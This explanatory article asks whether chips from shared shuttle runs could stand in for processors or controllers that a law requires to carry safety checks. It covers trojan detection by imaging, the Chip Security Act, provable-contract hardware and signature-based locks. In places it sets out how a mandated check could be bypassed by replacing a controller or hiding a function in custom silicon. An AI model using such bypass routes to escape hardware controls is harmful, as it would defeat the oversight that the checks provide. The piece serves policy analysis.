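The researchers could not alter finished chips, so one of them changed ten cells in each layout file, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The others had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were. They removed silicon from the back of each chip to expose the layer containing the cells, took several thousand images with an electron microscope, and used software to compare the images with the layout files. They found 37 of the 40 changes. The table is based on figures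 from Puschner and colleagues.

| Process | Cells | Area examined | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

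Dirt caused 161 of the 517 false alarms. On the 28 nm chip, one speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum suggest that a clean room and a microscope designed for chips would improve the results.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images with better software and detected every change. However, they also found that some cells with different functions look alike in such images, especially at 28 nm.

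Imaging shows whether a chip matches its layout, so a chip made faithfully from a layout without the required feature would pass. Inspectors therefore have to check the layout first. Imaging also destroys the chip, but the foundry prints every die in a batch from the same masks, so one sample is good evidence about the others.

An inspector without a trusted layout would have to photograph every layer and rebuild the netlist from the images. Karadağ and colleagues report that the equipment can cost millions of dollars and that perfect results require several copies of the chip. Published papers mostly cover processes from 180 nm to 28 nm, a range that includes nearly all the open kits that a factory can make chips with. Only four deal with chips at 22 nm or below.

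### The effort for small and large chips

Scaling up the published figures gives a rough idea of the work involved. The small chip in the table below is a 20 mm² die with 500,000 gates, about the same gate density as ETH Zürich's Basilisk processor. The large chip has 30 billion transistors, the limit in the US foundry rule, or 7.5 billion gates at four transistors per gate. It occupies 333 mm² of 7 nm silicon.

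| Task | Small shuttle chip | Large processor |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a fixed block with the approved shapes | Automatic | Automatic |
| Turn the netlist into readable code with AI | $600 | $9 million |
| Photograph the cell layer with one microscope | 2 weeks | 17 months |
| Review false alarms from the images | 150 | 1.8 million |

The AI costs are estimated at the same price per gate as for the cut-down 80386, where a run cost about $25. The imaging times and false alarms are based on Puschner and colleagues' 90 nm results for the small chip and their 28 nm results for the large one.

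Nobody has shown that AI recovery works at either size, and the cost may not rise in proportion to the number of gates. The figures for the large chip could be too high because much of a big processor is memory and repeated circuits, which an inspector may need to analyse only once. But 7 nm features require finer images than 28 nm ones, so photographing them would probably take longer than 17 months.

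A $600 analysis is affordable for an $8,000 slot, but two weeks of microscope time for every order would be impractical. If one specialist needed a week to interpret each design, a 40-slot run would take 40 weeks, compared with the two days in wafer.space's first schedule.

Large processors take far more work to inspect, but there are fewer of them and each one is worth much more. A regulator could require the designer to supply source code and formal proofs, then spend months checking a single product. Even $9 million is small compared with the roughly $500 million of wafers that TSMC made for Sophgo.

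## Could a chip from a shared run replace one that must carry a safety check?

Inspectors need a rule to check designs against, but as of early December 2026 none of the main proposals for location or safety checks in AI chips is in force. The proposals also differ widely in which chips they would cover. The narrowest would apply only to exported data-centre processors, while the broadest would also apply to drones and laboratory machines, which can run on very simple chips.

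### Hardware that demands a proof

The broadest proposal comes from *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research. They want sensitive hardware to act only after checking that the action meets a formal specification, a rule precise enough for a program to apply. They call this a provable contract.

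The scheme relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. An untrusted AI system could write a program together with a proof that the program obeys the specification. A small checker in the hardware would check the proof and block the program if any step was wrong. One existing checker for mathematical proofs is only 300 lines of Python. A contract could also require a digital signature showing that someone with authority approved the action.

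Tegmark and Omohundro describe a scenario in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. In their plan, the design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would not work without a proof of safety. Chip manufacturing plants "would not sell GPUs without provable safety checks" (GPUs are the processors that do most AI computing). The equipment that makes GPUs would need a contract too.

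Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest simpler controls. A chip could contain a clock and stop running an AI program after an expiry date, or use satellite positioning to work only in permitted places. It could also need a steady supply of digital tokens, so that a regulator could shut it down by withholding them. They acknowledge that some parts of their overall plan do not exist yet.

### The US Chip Security Act

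American lawmakers have the narrower aim of stopping people from smuggling AI chips to China. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Senate bill covers chips in two export classes, 3A090 and 3A001.z, which include high-performance AI chips. The House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a July draft, also lists two classes of computer.

The most detailed recent text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered in June for the House version of the annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show whether somebody has illegally diverted the product. It could be a regular inspection, a signed statement from a company that still controls the chips,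 or a location check by ping.

In a ping check, a server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. The chip must also sign its reply with a secret key, or another device nearby could answer in its place.

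Huizenga's text does not apply these requirements to:

- companies that manufacture the chips but do not design them
- chips that nobody designed or marketed for AI data centres
- chips inside the United States

It also does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geographical lock or any physical change to the hardware for location checks. This differs greatly from Tegmark and Omohundro's plan. The text would not require a foundry like TSMC to refuse a design, and the layout might contain no special circuit for an inspector to find.

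Congress is close to a decision on the Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In July, senior senators planned to add it and two other chip bills to their defence bill, according to a news report republished as Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the final defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The package's final text is due this month.

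Even if the Chip Security Act became law before the end of the year, its first requirements might not arrive until December 2027. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the original bill allowed only 180 days and that stricter mechanisms could now take about four years. Rehman, who has no legal background, also wants random inspections because a company that knew the date could move smuggled chips in or out beforehand.

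| Proposal | Chips or machines covered | Check | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable contracts | GPUs, chip-making equipment, drones, DNA synthesizers and other sensitive devices | Proof or signature before the device acts | Research proposal |
| Chip Security Act (June text) | Exported AI data-centre chips | Evidence that nobody has diverted the chip | In negotiations over the defence bill |
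| Bill Foster's planned bill | Advanced GPUs | Valid licence before the chip can connect | Planned for 2027 |

Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who once designed chips, is also a sponsor of the Chip Security Act. Reuters reported on his earlier plan to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. His new plan would be closer to a usage check than a location check.

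In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called even the current bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account. Reuters separately interviewed technical experts, who agreed with Foster that the tracking technology is readily available.

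### Replacing an AI processor

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of whether shuttle chips could replace chips that must carry a safety check. The two cases below are inferences from published prices, speeds and rules.

Suppose a law required every AI processor to contain a proof checker. A company that wanted to run a program the checker would block could try to have its own processor made without the checker on an open process. But even a die packed with multipliers would fall short of the US threshold for controlled AI chips by a factor of thousands, and the connections between dies would be too slow to combine many of them.

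Some shared runs use much newer processes, but their operators approve customers first and usually supply only a few dozen chips. The US foundry rule also presumes that a chip at 16 nm or below is an AI chip. Someone who wanted enough capable processors for a data centre would probably have more success deceiving a large foundry directly, as Sophgo allegedly did to obtain millions of dies for Huawei.

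The performance gap would narrow if a foundry opened a newer process. A 28 nm kit might fit about 40 times as many multipliers into the same area as a 180 nm one, since (180/28)² is about 41. If the multipliers also ran ten times as fast, a slot filled with 8-bit units would score about 270 on the US performance scale, around an eighteenth of the 4,800 threshold. This estimate is crude because node labels do not match real sizes exactly and memory would still be a bottleneck. It suggests that regulators should reconsider the AI case if an open 28 nm kit reaches public shuttles.

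The gap protects a safety check only if the check is on the die that does the arithmetic. An AI server contains many small supporting chips, and a designer could put the location or licence check on one of those. Replacing that chip would require only a simple controller that the rest of the server accepted, not an AI processor.

### Replacing a controller

A DNA synthesizer builds a strand one chemical letter at a time by opening valves in the right order. Adding a letter takes at least several seconds, and a 50 MHz chip has 50 million clock ticks a second. A drone has to react faster, but if it adjusts its motors 1,000 times a second, the same chip still has 50,000 ticks for each adjustment. Early hobby drones flew with 8-bit processors running at 16 MHz.

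Shuttle customers have already made processors that could do this work. Leaving out a mandated check would make the chip easier to design, since a proof checker needs its own logic and memory. The builder would still have to buy sensors and circuits that can handle the motor current, but these are ordinary products.

Because performance does not prevent the substitution, some other part of the machine has to reject the new chip. It can do this with a secret key:

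1. The maker of an approved controller stores a different secret key in each chip and publishes or certifies the matching public key.
2. When the controller sends a command to another part, such as a motor driver, that part replies with a random number. The controller uses its secret key to sign the command and the number together.
3. The motor driver checks the signature with the public key and carries out the command only if the signature is valid.

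A chip without an approved key fails the third step, however well it imitates everything else. Copying the approved chip's layout doesn't help, because the maker adds the key after manufacture. The random number prevents anyone from reusing a recorded signature. The signature must also cover the command, because otherwise it would show only that an approved chip was somewhere in the machine, not that the chip was in control.

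Someone who extracted the secret key from an approved chip could put it into a chip with no safety check. If every chip has its own key, the maker can block a stolen key without disabling the other chips. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the key, but they warn that an attacker could trigger the sensors to disable the machine.

### Who builds the rest of the machine

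Whether a key works as a safeguard depends on the other parts. The table covers the case where a shuttle chip without a key replaces the approved controller.

| Machine | Part that could refuse the chip | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with motor drivers that demand a signature | Each motor driver | The motors stay off |
| Drone that needs permission from a server | The server | It gets no permission, but can still fly if nothing on board depends on the answer |
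| DNA synthesizer with a locked valve in its chemical cartridge | The cartridge | The valve stays shut |
| Machine built entirely from ordinary parts | None | The machine works |

The first and third machines are safe only while their owner keeps the locked parts. A drone owner who can replace the controller can probably replace the motor drivers too. The cartridge is better protected, because it contains the chemicals and the owner needs a new cartridge when they run out.

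If one person builds the whole machine, none of its parts need to require a signature. Tegmark and Omohundro expect networks of protected devices to detect intruders more reliably than single devices could, but a home-built machine does not have to join such a network. Control then depends on things the builder cannot make. For example, chemical suppliers can check their customers. Airports and cities can also look for drones that fly without permission, whatever chip is inside them.

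### What a shuttle adds to ordinary parts

Someone who wants a controller without a safety check does not need a shuttle today, because they can buy a microcontroller and load any program onto it. Microcontrollers cost from less than a dollar to several dollars and arrive within days. An FPGA costs more, but the buyer can configure it to work like many kinds of digital chip.

For nearly everyone who wants to avoid a safety check, a microcontroller is a better choice than a chip from a shared run. Fitting 1,000 machines with $2 microcontrollers would cost $2,000. The cheapest wafer.space order costs $3,000, or $4,500 with the chips mounted on small circuit boards. The buyer must also supply a finished design and wait at least four months, and the first version may not work.

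Custom silicon would matter more if the law required every new microcontroller and FPGA to contain a check. Old and second-hand chips would remain available for years, so shuttles would become important only gradually. Custom silicon would also matter more if the buyer needed an analogue or radio circuit that no ordinary product provides, or a chip that looks like the approved part to anyone who opens the machine.

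A company could also hide a function in a chip it sells to others. A careful customer may be able to inspect a microcontroller's program, and its owner can replace it, but a function built into a custom chip is harder to find and impossible to remove. In this case the chip's users are the ones at risk, so they have a reason to help with testing.

A custom chip does not give its owner an approved key in any of these situations. A shuttle run can produce a chip that lacks the check, but a properly designed lock will not accept that chip without an approved key.

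### Four ways to tighten the shuttle route

Governments could require shuttle operators to register customers, ask what each chip is for, add a fixed safety block, or inspect some designs. All four measures would burden shuttle users immediately, but the safety benefit would be small as long as unlocked microcontrollers were on sale.

Registration is probably the cheapest option. An operator would verify each buyer's identity and keep it with the layout file so investigators could trace a suspicious chip. If this took 15 minutes per customer, checking the almost 1,900 designs on Tiny Tapeout's ordinary runs this year would take about 475 hours. At an assumed $30 an hour, that would add $7.50 to a typical bill of $300. The greater burden would fall on people who lack accepted documents, and on workshops where dozens of beginners submit designs in a few days.

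A threshold would exempt most of them. If the duty applied only to orders of 100 chips or more, it would cover every wafer.space customer but not someone buying a single Tiny Tapeout board or 40 samples from IHP. Splitting a large order to avoid the check would be expensive, since a thousand Tiny Tapeout boards would cost €100,000 at last year's price of €100 each.

Purpose declarations give the operator more information, but customers can easily falsify them. Georgia Tech's 13-question form shows that universities can accept them. Someone designing a motor driver could state its purpose in a sentence, but the designer of a general-purpose processor or an FPGA may not know how people will use it. A small firm might also hesitate to describe an unreleased product. The main benefit is legal, since it is easier to punish a customer for a false statement than for leaving out a circuit that no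 form mentioned.

A required block would burden the smallest designs most. A block the size of the 0.2 mm² processor core in *Wildcat* would take up under 2% of the space inside the pad ring of a full wafer.space slot, but 12% in a quarter slot. The real shares would be higher, because that core was designed for SkyWater's process, which is denser than wafer.space's. Someone would also have to load keys into each batch of 1,000 dies. On a student's amplifier test chip, the block would have nothing to control. Exempting such chips would save space, but inspectors would have to judge which chips qualify.

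Random inspection would leave most designs alone and need not delay them. One specialist taking a week per design could examine 12 of a run's 40 designs during the 12 weeks at the foundry, and the operator could hold back any suspicious chips before shipping. The surprise inspections that Rehman wants for data centres are less important here because a customer cannot change a layout after submitting it. Customers must only be unable to predict whose design the inspector will choose.

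The chance of catching someone who places n orders that break the rule is

1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

where f is the fraction of designs inspected and d is the chance that an inspection finds the missing feature. With f at 30% and d at 50%, roughly what AI agents achieved in the closest published test, a single order has a 15% chance of discovery. Ten orders have an 80% chance. Random inspection would therefore deter a company that uses shuttles regularly much more than a person who needs only one batch.

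Inspection would also cost more than registration. A specialist on $100,000 a year would earn about $23,000 in 12 weeks, and AI analysis at $600 per design would add $7,200. Spread over 40 slots, that is about $760 each, which is 10% of the price of a full slot or 25% of the price of a quarter slot. A research institute could afford this, but some hobbyists would drop out. A government that wanted the inspections could pay for them, as Germany already pays for some free chip runs.

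Any of these rules would work better if they applied to foundries, since customers can switch operators more easily than they can switch foundries. But Huizenga's text exempts companies that only manufacture chips.

### The dispute over mandates

Supporters of proof-based safety want to prevent harm rather than punish it afterward. Laws work partly because people fear the courts, and Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that this fear would restrain an advanced AI. They compare their plan to drug regulation, which requires a company to show that a product is safe before selling it, except that hardware would enforce the rule automatically. They also quote the saying that security is only as good as its weakest link, and by that standard any way to get an unlocked controller is a problem.

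*Provably safe systems* uses two different tests for which hardware to control. At one point it would bind all providers of "sufficiently powerful hardware", and a 180 nm chip would fall far below that threshold. Elsewhere it includes every sensitive device, and its table of definitions mentions chemical synthesis as well as GPUs. A law based on computing power would miss the chip in a DNA synthesizer. Basing the law on the danger of the machine would cover that chip, but the shuttle operator would have to know which machine it was for.

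Critics doubt that anyone can write a useful specification of safety. Whether a new DNA sequence is harmful depends on biology that no formal rule fully describes, so a sequence could be proven to meet the specification and still be dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that many valuable rules are much simpler, such as preventing access to a computer without valid credentials. A rule that a synthesizer make only sequences signed by a screening service would also be simple. The proof would show only that the synthesizer follows this rule, and people would still have to judge the sequences.

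Another common objection is that protecting existing infrastructure does not stop an opponent from building their own. The home-built machine is a small example, and better proofs would not solve this problem. Supporters can fairly answer that building a complete synthesizer takes more skill, time and purchases than replacing one chip, so suppliers and the police have more chances to notice.

Mandatory features could also create new weaknesses. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location checks could make American chips, and the systems that use them, less secure. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, responds that ping checks protect privacy and would let American companies export more chips, because officials could worry less about smuggling. The security objection is more serious for a block that every shuttle chip had to contain, because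 hobbyists and small firms would depend on somebody else to find and fix its faults, and nobody can change a circuit after manufacture.

The open-silicon community does not appear to have taken a public position on safety mandates for old processes. But it usually argues for open kits on the grounds that approval procedures shut students out and that secrecy about old processes protects little, and both arguments would count against heavy screening. A strict rule in the United States, Germany and Singapore might also send some designers to ICsprout in China.

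Open chips could also help people who want mandatory safety checks. A proof checker is useful only if everyone trusts it, and Tegmark and Omohundro call for research into hardware that outsiders can inspect easily. A checker made on an open process would suit this purpose because its source and layout can be public. A few hundred lines of checking code would probably fit on a small shuttle processor, although long proofs would need external memory. The checker would be slow, but it could hold the key that a drone's motor drivers or a synthesizer's valves require.
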